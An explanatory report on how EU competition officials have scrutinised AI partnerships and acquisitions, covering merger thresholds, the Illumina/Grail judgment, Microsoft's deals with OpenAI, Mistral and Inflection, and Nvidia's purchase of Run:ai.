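# EU competition chiefs and their scrutiny of AI partnerships

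## The officials, their powers and the 2024 consultation on generative AI

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, enforces EU competition law. It reviews large mergers and can fine firms that collude or abuse a dominant position. Since 2023, part of this work has concerned artificial intelligence. Developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt) need more computing power than most start-ups can pay for, and many have obtained it through partnerships with large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Such a partnership may combine an investment, a contract for computing and a licence to the developer's models, without either firm buying the other. Legislators wrote merger law mainly for purchases, so officials have had to work out which of these deals they can review and what harm to look for.

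### Who decides

The Directorate-General for Competition (DG COMP) does the casework. Its staff request information, question rivals and customers, and draft decisions. A chief competition economist leads a team that advises on the economic evidence. The Commission's college of 27 commissioners makes the final decision, on a proposal from the commissioner for competition. Firms can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

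Margrethe Vestager, a Danish politician, was competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024. From 2019 she also oversaw digital policy, which partly explains why many of her remarks on AI go well beyond competition. Teresa Ribera, previously Spain's minister for the ecological transition, succeeded her in December 2024.

Olivier Guersent, a French official, was director-general of DG COMP from January 2020 until the summer of 2025. Linsey McCallum led it in the interim. The post had no permanent holder for about eight months, according to *Whelan at the Wheel* (2026), a commentary on the succession by the law firm Freshfields. Anthony Whelan, an Irish lawyer, took over on 14 April 2026. His official European Commission CV lists almost six years as digital adviser to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, then a few months as DG COMP's deputy director-general for state aid.

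In July 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale professor and former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, as its chief competition economist. French politicians, including President Emmanuel Macron, objected to an American in the role, and critics also cited her past consulting for large technology companies. She withdrew within about a week. The Commission appointed Emanuele Tarantino, an Italian economist, to the post in October 2024.

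### The legal powers

Under the EU Merger Regulation, the Commission reviews concentrations, which are mergers or deals that give one firm lasting control over all or part of another. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence through shares, contracts or other means. A minority shareholder that can veto the budget or business plan may have control, but an investor without such rights may not, even after investing billions.

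Firms must notify a concentration to the Commission, and wait for clearance, if their turnover meets either of two sets of thresholds:

- The firms together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €250 million.
- The firms together have worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion, and at least two of them each have EU turnover above €100 million. In addition, in each of at least three member states, their combined turnover exceeds €100 million and at least two of them each exceed €25 million.

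Neither set of turnover thresholds applies if each firm earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. When reviewing a deal, the Commission asks whether it would significantly impede effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. A first review takes 25 working days and an in-depth review takes another 90, though both can be extended.

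The thresholds are based on turnover, not the price of the deal. Vestager (2024), in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, called this a jurisdictional gap, because highly valued technology start-ups typically have too little turnover to meet them. Article 22 of the regulation partly addresses the gap by letting a member state ask the Commission to review a deal below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to affect competition significantly on that state's territory. Since the Court of Justice's Illumina/Grail judgment of September 2024, a state that has its own merger law can make such a referral only if that law lets it review the deal. By then, a number of states had already given their authorities a call-in power, which lets them demand notification of a deal below their own thresholds and can therefore make a referral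 possible.

Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty govern firms' conduct, whether or not anyone has acquired control. Article 101 prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, unless they bring efficiencies that consumers share. Article 102 prohibits abuse of dominance. Fines under either can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover. In her webinar speech, Vestager said that under the Court's Towercast judgment, national authorities can also use the antitrust rules to examine a merger after it has closed, though she preferred review beforehand, which she considered faster and more certain.

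Antitrust investigations often last years, so the Commission can also order interim measures, which bind a firm while the case is running. It must show that the firm appears to have broken the law and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission has seldom used this power. The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives an example from the chip industry. In October 2019 the Commission imposed interim measures on Broadcom over six agreements that pushed makers of set-top boxes and modems to buy from it exclusively or nearly so. A year later Broadcom settled the case with binding commitments.

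Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates large platforms as gatekeepers for listed services such as search engines, operating systems and social networks. Gatekeepers must then meet standing obligations, without any finding of abuse. Generative AI is not a listed service, but *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, by the DG COMP officials Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), describes two ways in which the DMA can still reach it. An AI company might offer a listed service and grow large enough for designation, or a gatekeeper might build AI functions into an already designated service, which would extend the obligations to those functions. Gatekeepers must also inform the Commission of certain acquisitions, which helps officials spot deals but gives them no power to block them.

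### Vestager and Guersent on AI

In June 2023, during a public debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity, Vestager told the BBC that she thought extinction unlikely and discrimination the more pressing danger. According to Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*, she gave the examples of a bank deciding on a mortgage and a municipality providing social services, either of which might use AI that disadvantages people because of their gender, colour or postcode.

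She discussed the extinction debate at greater length the following April, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*, Vestager (2024) called it "a debate worth having" but said it should not distract from present risks. She described those risks as existential too, because they affect whether a person gets a loan, a university place or the right medical treatment. After the speech, she spoke of "individual existential risks" in an interview for Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024). Her ranking of the risks was political, as she gave no estimate in the Princeton speech of how likely either kind of harm was. The remedies she proposed there were the EU's AI Act and international agreements, neither of which is a tool of competition law.

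Her view of AI markets came from her experience with online platforms. She admitted in Princeton that regulators had "probably" come to that problem too late. Later that month she met Mistral AI, a French AI developer, and then posted on X that early action could prevent a few large players from dominating AI as they had dominated platforms. PYMNTS's *EU Antitrust Chief Margrethe Vestager Says AI Needs ‘Vibrant Competition’* quotes the post.

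She set out the argument most fully in a speech on 28 June 2024 (reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). She argued that concentration was highest in the training of large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. Training takes data, computing power, cloud infrastructure and talent in quantities that only a few firms have. She expected a handful of companies that already held market power to lead the sale of AI, and thought they could use network effects (a service gains value as more people use it) to control new markets. At a separate seminar, according to Digital Watch's *EU antitrust chief calls for scrutiny of AI impact on merger control*, she named data, cloud space and chips as the barriers facing European start-ups.

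In June and again in September 2024, Vestager called partnerships between large firms and small developers generally pro-competitive, because they give developers the inputs they lack. But she worried that they could entrench market positions, "especially through exclusivity rights". A single contract can both supply a start-up with computing power and tie it to the supplier. Officials can check for exclusivity clauses, but a developer may depend on a single supplier without one because moving elsewhere costs too much.

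Near the end of her term, she returned to the subject of human judgement. She told MLex, a regulatory news service, that people who are lazy about AI risk becoming "just the meat to the machine".

Guersent spoke at the same June workshop in Brussels as Vestager. The lawyer Vandenborre (2024), in *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, reports that Guersent summarised what companies and others had told the Commission about barriers to entry. Some had asked for regulation that came neither too early nor too late. She reports no opinion from him on any particular deal.

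### The consultation and the joint statement

The workshop was one step in an inquiry that began on 9 January 2024, when the European Commission invited views on competition in generative AI and in virtual worlds (immersive digital environments) by 11 March (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, 2024). The Commission also sent questions to several large digital companies and disclosed that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under the Merger Regulation. In March it followed up with formal antitrust requests for information to companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok.

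The consultation drew about 120 submissions on generative AI, most of them from companies or business representatives. This affects how much weight the results can bear, as does the make-up of the June workshop. According to Vandenborre, the generative AI panel agreed that authorities should see partnerships as pro-competitive and that over-enforcement might deter large firms from forming more. The four panellists included a competition lawyer from Google and the general counsel of Mistral, which had signed a partnership with Microsoft a few months earlier. A panellist in a later session wanted a tougher approach and asked whether authorities should judge AI mergers by a "balance of harms" instead of a balance of probabilities. Under such a standard, an authority could stop a deal that would probably do no harm if the possible harm were grave enough.

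Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* on 23 July 2024 for the Commission, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission. They warned that a few companies could control the key inputs and that large digital firms could extend their existing power into AI, for instance through their control of distribution. They thought partnerships and investments could worsen both risks if major firms used them to "undermine or coopt competitive threats". They also worried that authors and other creators may find few buyers for their content and have to accept what those buyers offer.

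The signatories agreed on three principles:

- Fair dealing: firms with market power should not use tactics that exclude rivals.
- Interoperability: AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the agencies will examine closely any claim that this has to come at the expense of privacy or security.
- Choice: customers should be able to switch, and the agencies will check that investments by incumbents in newcomers are not a way of sidestepping merger enforcement.

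The four signatories described their decisions as "sovereign and independent", so the statement committed none of them to follow another's findings. By February 2025 three of the four, Vestager and both Americans, had left office.

### The September 2024 policy brief

On 19 September 2024 the Commission published the results of the inquiry in a policy brief by Kowalski and colleagues. They follow generative AI from its inputs to its users and look for ways a firm could shut others out at each stage.

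The first input is data. Training a foundation model takes very large amounts of high-quality data, and it is unclear how copyright law applies to it. Large companies have begun to license content from publishers and news outlets, at prices that can shut out start-ups without a platform's funding. AI-generated data cannot fully replace real-world data.

Developers also need thousands of specialised chips. At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly twelve months for an H100, then the standard AI chip from Nvidia, the market leader. By the time of the brief, the wait had fallen to three or four months, but a single chip still cost up to $30,000 or $40,000. Renting chips through the cloud is also expensive, so in several partnerships the start-up gets computing at cost and the larger firm gets access to the start-up's technology and intellectual property. Changing cloud provider later is hard,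 partly because of credits and volume discounts and partly because systems do not interoperate well.

The last input is skilled people. Respondents said they were generally scarce and that start-ups struggled to match their salaries, but did not report widespread use of non-compete clauses. Kowalski and colleagues connect the scarcity with acqui-hires, in which a company hires most of another firm's key staff, and often licenses its technology, without buying the firm. Besides these inputs, developers need distribution. They have to reach users through phones, office software, search engines and cloud marketplaces, most of which other companies own.

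From this chain Kowalski and colleagues derive five ways in which competition could suffer:

1. A large firm with privileged access to an input could share it with one partner exclusively, or deny it to rivals. A dominant company that sells cloud services and also develops models might refuse its cloud to competing developers. It might sign up the only good source of data in a specialised field, or hire so many of a rival's staff that the rival in effect dissolves.
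2. A firm with a powerful model could distort the markets for applications. It might tie the model to its search engine, or display it more prominently than competing models on its own marketplace.
3. Agreements between competitors could weaken the rivalry between them or serve as a channel for commercially sensitive information.
4. A vertically integrated firm could squeeze margins, charging so much for an input, relative to its own price to customers, that rivals who depend on the input cannot make a profit.
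5. A firm could buy a young competitor in order to end the threat from it (a killer acquisition), or buy one and abandon its own competing project (a reverse killer acquisition).

The first two theories have the strongest legal basis. The Commission had already won cases against Google over self-preferencing in shopping search and over tying on Android phones, and Kowalski and colleagues expect the same theories to apply to generative AI. All five remain hypotheses, however, based on submissions and unfinished investigations, and several trends described in the same paper weaken them. Developers were producing smaller models that run on a phone, which reduces the advantage of scale, and some were releasing models for others to reuse. Respondents also disagreed about how strong network effects would be. Running costs, on the other hand, favour large firms more than they did in earlier digital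 markets, because every answer from a model costs money to compute and a popular service therefore stays expensive long after training ends.

Dominance is also hard to measure, because many models earned little revenue in 2024 and sales were therefore a poor measure of market power. Kowalski and colleagues suggest counting users, the volume of text processed, downloads or calls from other software. These measures could easily rank the same companies differently, and the choice among them may matter a good deal in an Article 102 case, where market share is the usual starting point. Kowalski and colleagues would also credit a partnership with efficiencies if it led to a product that neither firm could have made alone, spread expertise, or reduced dependence on a scarce input.

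### Legal force and the 2025 update

Neither the joint statement nor the brief binds anyone. To act against a company, the Commission would still have to define a market, prove its case on the facts and defend the decision in court. The brief has the weaker status, since Vestager signed the statement, whereas the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024) describes the brief as the work of staff and expressly not a Commission position. However, a company that answers one of the antitrust requests for information with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

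In its note for an OECD meeting in December 2025, the European Union called the brief the Commission's own "assessment" and credited the Commission with identifying the risks in it. It also reused a passage on aggressive acquisitions that Kowalski and colleagues had written about virtual worlds, applying it to AI infrastructure. This suggests that the Commission now endorses the brief's analysis, though it does not give the brief legal force.

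The note also says more about chips than the brief does. The worldwide shortage and the uptake of AI had, in the EU's words, made dominant firms' chips "almost indispensable", and those firms might use that position to keep customers from competitors. The Commission disclosed preliminary investigations into cloud services and several types of AI chip, without naming a company. In June 2024 Vestager had mentioned preliminary investigations only in "AI-related markets". The supply of public computing had also grown. Kowalski and colleagues had counted eight European public supercomputers in operation and a ninth under construction. By the end of 2025 the EU had announced 19 "AI Factories", supercomputers adapted to AI and open to industry and researchers, and was planning five much larger sites at an estimated cost of €20 billion.

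The note cites earlier cases against Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom as evidence that chip markets are vulnerable to abuse. The Intel case also shows how slowly such cases can move. The Commission first found an abuse in May 2009. In 2022 the General Court annulled the findings on Intel's rebates and the entire fine, but upheld the finding that Intel had paid computer makers to delay or restrict products with rival chips. The Commission imposed a new fine for those payments in September 2023, more than fourteen years after its first decision.

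## Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion. The most detailed public account of the partnership is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in which the UK's CMA considered whether it could review the deal under British merger law.

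### What Microsoft got from OpenAI

OpenAI was a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. Microsoft and other investors could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and any profit above the cap went to the nonprofit. Under the reported terms of the 2023 investment, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profit until it had recouped its money, and a 49% stake after that (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

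The January 2023 contracts required OpenAI to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They also gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property that was exclusive except for OpenAI's own right to use it. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's voting rights covered only the usual protections for a financial investor, and it could no longer appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 contracts had let it name one director of the nonprofit, but it never did.

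On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered a job to any employee who wanted one. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the board. In December Microsoft obtained the right to place a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board. It gave up that right in July 2024.

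### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

By 18 April 2024, three months after the Commission announced its check on the investment, officials had decided against a formal investigation because the deal fell short of a takeover, according to Stolton (2024). Vestager confirmed this on 28 June in a speech that IEU Monitoring reprinted. She said the key question was whether Microsoft had acquired control "on a lasting basis" and that a thorough review had found it had not. She gave no reasons, and because nobody had notified a merger, there was no formal decision to publish. Outsiders therefore have to judge the finding largely from evidence the CMA collected.

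Britain's CMA can review a deal that gives one firm "material influence" over another, a lower standard than control in EU law. It believed that Microsoft had held such influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it was too late to act on that. It therefore examined whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, meaning the ability to determine OpenAI's commercial policy, and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had not. Control in EU law is close to de facto control, except that a veto over strategic decisions can be enough.

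Microsoft had little formal power over OpenAI. Under EU law, a minority investor's normal protections, such as a veto over winding up the company, do not count as control. The CMA found that Microsoft's rights were generally of this type. OpenAI decided which models to build and what research to pursue. Microsoft's observer seat gave it access to the board's discussions but no vote. Microsoft gave up the seat a few weeks after Vestager announced the finding, so that decision cannot explain the result.

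The events of November 2023 are harder to interpret because the evidence of Microsoft's influence is mixed. Its job offers made the staff's threat to leave credible, and the CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without its support, which would seem to suggest decisive influence, since the board had not wanted him back. But the companies' internal documents showed that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors during the crisis, and that OpenAI's own executives and staff supplied much of the pressure. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, and they were not decisive. Control also has to last, and one successful intervention in an emergency does not establish that Microsoft could have done it again.

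The best argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI is its supply of computing. OpenAI's computing needs were growing fast, and Microsoft was its only supplier. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that OpenAI had found it harder to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In its guidance on jurisdiction, the Commission accepts that economic dependence can amount to control where very important long-term supply contracts, or credit from a supplier, are combined with structural links between the firms. In June 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's sole supplier, under a contract running to 2030, and also its largest investor.

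OpenAI's commercial record is mixed evidence of its independence from Microsoft. In early 2023 it discussed working with a software company that competed with Microsoft, asked Microsoft about it, and did not go ahead. Yet in August 2023 it launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers, and in May 2024 it added features for Google's file storage. It also made a deal with Apple, though this is weaker evidence of independence because Microsoft seems to have had no objection. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it, but in September 2024 it described potential levers that Microsoft had over five critical inputs. The companies were changing their contract around that time, so OpenAI may have had an interest in stressing its dependence.

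On this evidence the Commission's finding was probably right, but the case was closer than Vestager's brief statement suggests. The CMA gave particular weight to changes that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing, which the companies announced in January 2025, after the Commission's decision. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, which raised $6.6 billion and brought in several other large investors, also came after that decision. OpenAI was therefore more dependent on Microsoft when the Commission decided than when the CMA did.

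### The exclusivity clauses

Despite the finding on control, the Commission still examined the partnership under antitrust law. In the same June speech, Vestager announced new questions about whether "certain exclusivity clauses" harmed competitors. Stolton (2024) reported in *The EU plans to grill Microsoft rivals about the $13 billion* that officials would put these questions, which concerned OpenAI's exclusive use of Azure, to Microsoft's rivals.

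Exclusivity could foreclose rival cloud companies by depriving them of OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of AI computing, as a customer and by preventing them from offering its models to their own customers. The CMA had similar concerns. To bring a case under Article 102, the Commission would have to prove that Microsoft was dominant, which is not obvious in a cloud market it shares with Amazon and Google. Article 101 does not require dominance, but Microsoft could argue that it would not have invested so much, so early, without exclusivity.

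The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case or announced any other outcome. The European Union, in its note to the OECD of November 2025, mentioned preliminary investigations into cloud services but not these clauses. In the meantime the companies removed most of the exclusivity themselves:

- In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity over new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. It remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI could now pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned an initial investment of $100 billion.
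- In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft received about 27% of it and gave up the right of first refusal, while OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The exclusivity for the API stayed.
- On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could offer all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence, which runs to 2032, was no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts the share at 20%.

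The 27% stake did not in itself give Microsoft control, because the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the new company's directors. There is no public sign that the Commission's questions led to the new terms. A commercial dispute seems a more likely cause. Quartz (2026) cites a report that Microsoft had considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud agreement between them.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025), OpenAI also raised its own concerns about Google, Microsoft and Apple when it met Ribera's office on 24 September 2025, and asked officials to stop large platforms from locking in customers.

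Some of Microsoft's advantage remains, because OpenAI's products will normally appear on Azure first. The Commission can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends, so the old clauses could still lead to a case. Meanwhile, it has turned to the DMA, and in June 2026 it took the view that it should designate Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as gatekeepers, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026).

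### Mistral

The Mistral deal was far smaller. On 26 February 2024 Microsoft announced that it would offer the French company's models on Azure and invest €15 million. Verdict reports that the investment gave Microsoft no shares at first but would convert into equity at Mistral's next funding round. Investors had valued Mistral at about €2 billion two months earlier, so the stake would be less than 1%. On 27 February, according to Fortune (2024), the Commission said it was analysing the agreement.

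Mistral's deal with Microsoft angered members of the European Parliament, mainly because Mistral had lobbied for exemptions during the negotiations on the AI Act. It had argued that strict rules would handicap European start-ups against American giants, and it was now in partnership with one. Brando Benifei, who had overseen the drafting of the act in Parliament, told RTÉ that the deal was further proof that Parliament had been right not to weaken the safety rules for the most powerful models. French members of parliament worried about competition and sovereignty in the cloud sector, according to Euractiv's *French MPs voice sovereignty, competition concerns after Microsoft-Mistral AI deal*.

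Benifei complained about lobbying, which has no bearing on the test for control. The Commission does not appear to have taken the matter further, and Vestager did not mention Mistral in her June speech. In the UK, the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not even have material influence over Mistral, according to the law firm Weil. A small stake and a distribution contract could hardly have met the stricter EU standard. TechCentral.ie reports that when the two companies signed a further agreement in 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, stressed that it included no additional shares.

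### Inflection and the acqui-hire

Inflection was an American start-up with its own foundation model and a chatbot, Pi, that offered users emotional support and advice. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the company's three founders. It also made job offers to most of the staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection reportedly waived any legal claims over the hiring. It continued to exist but said it would switch to building AI for other companies.

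Microsoft argued that hiring people promotes competition and is not a merger. The argument has some merit, since employees can resign whenever they like and a non-exclusive licence leaves the seller free to use its own technology. However, a concentration under EU law can consist of acquiring part of a firm, including assets that carry a market position. In a statement of 18 September 2024, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said it thought Microsoft had done this because it had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, and Inflection was leaving those markets. In its view, the agreements together had changed the structure of the market in the same way as a purchase.

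Inflection's turnover was below the EU thresholds, and the companies had not notified the deal in any member state. In July 2024 the Commission therefore invited the member states to refer it under Article 22. Seven did, including the Netherlands through its competition authority, the ACM. According to the ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the authority's main worry was that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer with a fast-growing user base. The Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to accept the requests.

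### The Illumina/Grail judgment

On 3 September, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a 2020 agreement by Illumina, a US genetics company, to buy Grail, which was developing blood tests for the early detection of cancer. The price was $8 billion, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the companies did not have to notify the Commission or any member state of the deal.

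The Commission had discouraged referrals from states that could not review a deal themselves. It changed its approach in 2021 to catch acquisitions below the thresholds, as ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024) explains. After receiving a complaint about Grail, it invited referral requests. France made one, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it. Illumina challenged the Commission's acceptance of the request, lost before the General Court in July 2022, and appealed.

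The legal question was whether a state can refer a deal that it has no power to examine itself. The General Court had said yes, treating Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" for harmful deals that escape the thresholds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the higher court found no such mechanism in the regulation. It reasoned that companies must be able to work out easily whether an authority has to examine their deal, which authority that is, and what procedure applies. Thresholds give them that certainty, which they would lose if any state could refer any deal. A state with its own merger law can therefore refer only deals which that law covers, while a state without one can still refer any deal that meets the other conditions of Article 22. Legislators wrote the article largely for states without a merger law, but by 2024 only Luxembourg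 still lacked one.

The court annulled the Commission's decisions to take the case. The Commission then had to withdraw the measures based on them, including its prohibition of the merger and a €432 million fine on Illumina for completing it too early. McNelis, Crofts and Hirst (2024), in *Illumina's EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers' rights*, described dealmakers as applauding the ruling. Vestager said the same day that states with call-in powers could continue to refer deals (IEU Monitoring, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024).

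None of this helped with Inflection, because the seven states' merger laws did not let them review the deal, and all seven withdrew their requests. On 18 September, one day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision, but stated in the announcement that the deal was a concentration. The European Union repeated in its 2025 note that acqui-hires can be reviewable, citing this announcement as its authority. No EU court has examined the point, and Microsoft had no decision to challenge.

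National authorities had reached a similar view of the deal. The CMA found that it was a merger under UK law but raised no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition between the two companies. It cleared the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). The Commission might well have cleared it too if it had kept the case.

After the Commission dropped out, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined the Inflection deal. In a press release of 29 November 2024, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, it concluded that the hiring, the licence and the financial arrangements amounted to a de facto takeover. Besides its turnover thresholds, German law has a deal-value threshold of €400 million, and Microsoft had paid more than that. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users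 there, so the authority closed its case. If Pi had had more German users, the authority could have reviewed the deal and prohibited it if necessary, or referred it to the Commission even after Illumina/Grail.

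## Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai and planned purchase of Hugging Face

Italy's call-in power gave the Commission another way to review a small AI deal. On 31 October 2024, less than two months after the Illumina/Grail judgment, the Commission agreed to Italy's request to examine Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. According to Weil, this was the first Article 22 referral it accepted after the judgment.

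### How a $700 million deal reached Brussels

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do much of the computing in AI. A company that owns thousands of them rarely keeps them all busy, because one team may reserve chips it is not using while another team waits. Run:ai's software pools the chips. It queues jobs, assigns chips by priority, splits a chip between small jobs and reassigns it when they finish. The industry calls this GPU orchestration. When it announced the deal in April 2024, Nvidia said Run:ai had built its product on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, and had worked with Nvidia since 2020.

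Nvidia paid $700 million for Run:ai, according to PYMNTS. But the Commission's clearance announcement, reprinted in EU Reporter as *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, described Run:ai's turnover as "negligible". The deal therefore fell below the EU thresholds despite Nvidia's size. The price exceeded Germany's deal-value threshold, but, as with Inflection, that was not enough on its own to allow a German review.

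Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has had a call-in power since 2022. It can demand notification up to six months after a deal closes if the firms' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion, which Nvidia's did on its own. The authority must also see concrete risks to competition in Italy, a condition that depends on its judgement. Nvidia's later lawsuit centred on this discretion.

Nvidia notified the deal in Italy as the AGCM had demanded, and on 30 September the authority asked the Commission to take the case. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened EC investigation into the proposed acquisition of Run:ai Labs by NVIDIA* reports that the Commission considered itself well placed to do so because of its experience with similar cases in AI and digital infrastructure. ANSA's *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024) reports that the Commission also said the deal threatened to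 affect competition significantly, which is the condition for accepting a referral and not a verdict on the deal. Nvidia notified the Commission on 15 November. On 20 December, the last day of the first-phase review, the Commission cleared the deal without conditions.

### The two-step foreclosure theory

Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete with each other, so the purchase removed no direct rival. The Commission looked instead at whether Nvidia could exclude others by controlling which products worked together. The European Union described the theory in its 2025 note to the OECD. It has two steps:

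1. Nvidia stops its GPUs from working properly with the orchestration software of Run:ai's competitors. Customers who depend on Nvidia's chips then have to use Run:ai.
2. Nvidia stops Run:ai from working properly with other companies' GPUs. A data centre that wants to add chips from AMD, a smaller competitor, now needs a second system to manage them, which makes those chips less attractive.

Nvidia would thus use its strength in chips to win the software market, and then use the software to protect its position in chips. In such cases the Commission asks whether the merged firm could exclude rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether that would harm competition.

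The Commission found that Nvidia was probably already dominant in the worldwide market for discrete data-centre GPUs, meaning separate chips rather than graphics functions built into a general processor. But Nvidia lacked the technical ability to cut off Run:ai's competitors, because the tools that connect GPUs to orchestration software were widely used and many were open source. Those competitors confirmed this, and their evidence deserves weight because they would have been the first to suffer.

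The second step failed too, because Run:ai did not have a significant position. Customers could choose credible alternatives with similarly advanced features or write their own software. If Nvidia had made Run:ai incompatible with AMD's chips, a customer who wanted both brands could have used other software.

The same facts explain most of the finding on incentive. Trying to exclude rivals was likely to fail, so it would have brought Nvidia little and annoyed the data centres that buy its chips. The reasoning is weaker over the longer term because the facts could change. Nvidia designs its chips and much of the software that runs them, and it could make later generations harder for outsiders to support.

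The Commission had been stricter in 2023, when the chip company Broadcom bought VMware, which makes software for running several virtual machines on one server. Broadcom had only one competitor in adapters that connect servers to storage networks, and the Commission feared that VMware's software would stop working well with that competitor's products. It cleared the deal only after Broadcom promised continued access to VMware's interfaces and certification programme. Run:ai's customers had more alternatives, which makes the lack of conditions on Nvidia's purchase easier to defend.

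### ARTICLE 19's objection

Ten days before the clearance, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and eight other organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, asked for an in-depth investigation. Their submission, ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), begins with CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its GPUs. Developers have written a lot of AI software with CUDA, and it must be converted to run on competing chips. The groups expected Run:ai to become another such barrier, because Nvidia could withhold it from competing chipmakers or bundle it with GPUs and CUDA in a package those chipmakers could not match.

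The first of these fears is hard to defend. Run:ai supported only Nvidia's GPUs at the time, as Nvidia said in The Star's *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024), so competing chipmakers had no existing access to lose. They could have lost the chance of future access, but ARTICLE 19 mentions in a footnote that Intel and AMD were already working with other orchestration companies. This supports the Commission's finding that alternatives existed.

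The argument about packages is stronger, and the Commission asked market participants whether selling GPUs and orchestration software together would give a company an advantage. A package can attract customers, for instance through a discount, even when every product in it works with competing ones. But it excludes competitors only if they cannot put together a comparable offer, and a chipmaker with a choice of software partners probably can.

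Nvidia had promised to make Run:ai's software open source after the regulatory process. ARTICLE 19 and its partners warned that "open" can mean little, because a licence may forbid competing uses and a company can close a product once customers depend on it. In April 2025 Nvidia released Run:ai's scheduler, the part that assigns jobs to chips, under a standard open-source licence. This answers part of the objection, because anyone can keep using and changing that version whatever Nvidia does later. But Nvidia still sells the full platform as a commercial product. The Commission's clearance did not depend on the promise, so Nvidia had no legal duty to the Commission to release more.

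The submission also describes Europe's dependence on a single supplier of AI chips. That dependence existed before the deal and would have remained if the Commission had prohibited it. Under merger law, regulators assess what a particular deal changes, so the law is poorly suited to addressing a position that a company already holds. A dominant firm can also make a series of small purchases that are each harmless alone but together make the firm harder to challenge. The groups had a good point here, though they did not show that Run:ai was part of such a series. After the clearance, ARTICLE 19 published *European Commission*, which called for in-depth investigations, structural remedies and prohibitions, and expressed hope that the decision did not indicate the course Ribera would take.

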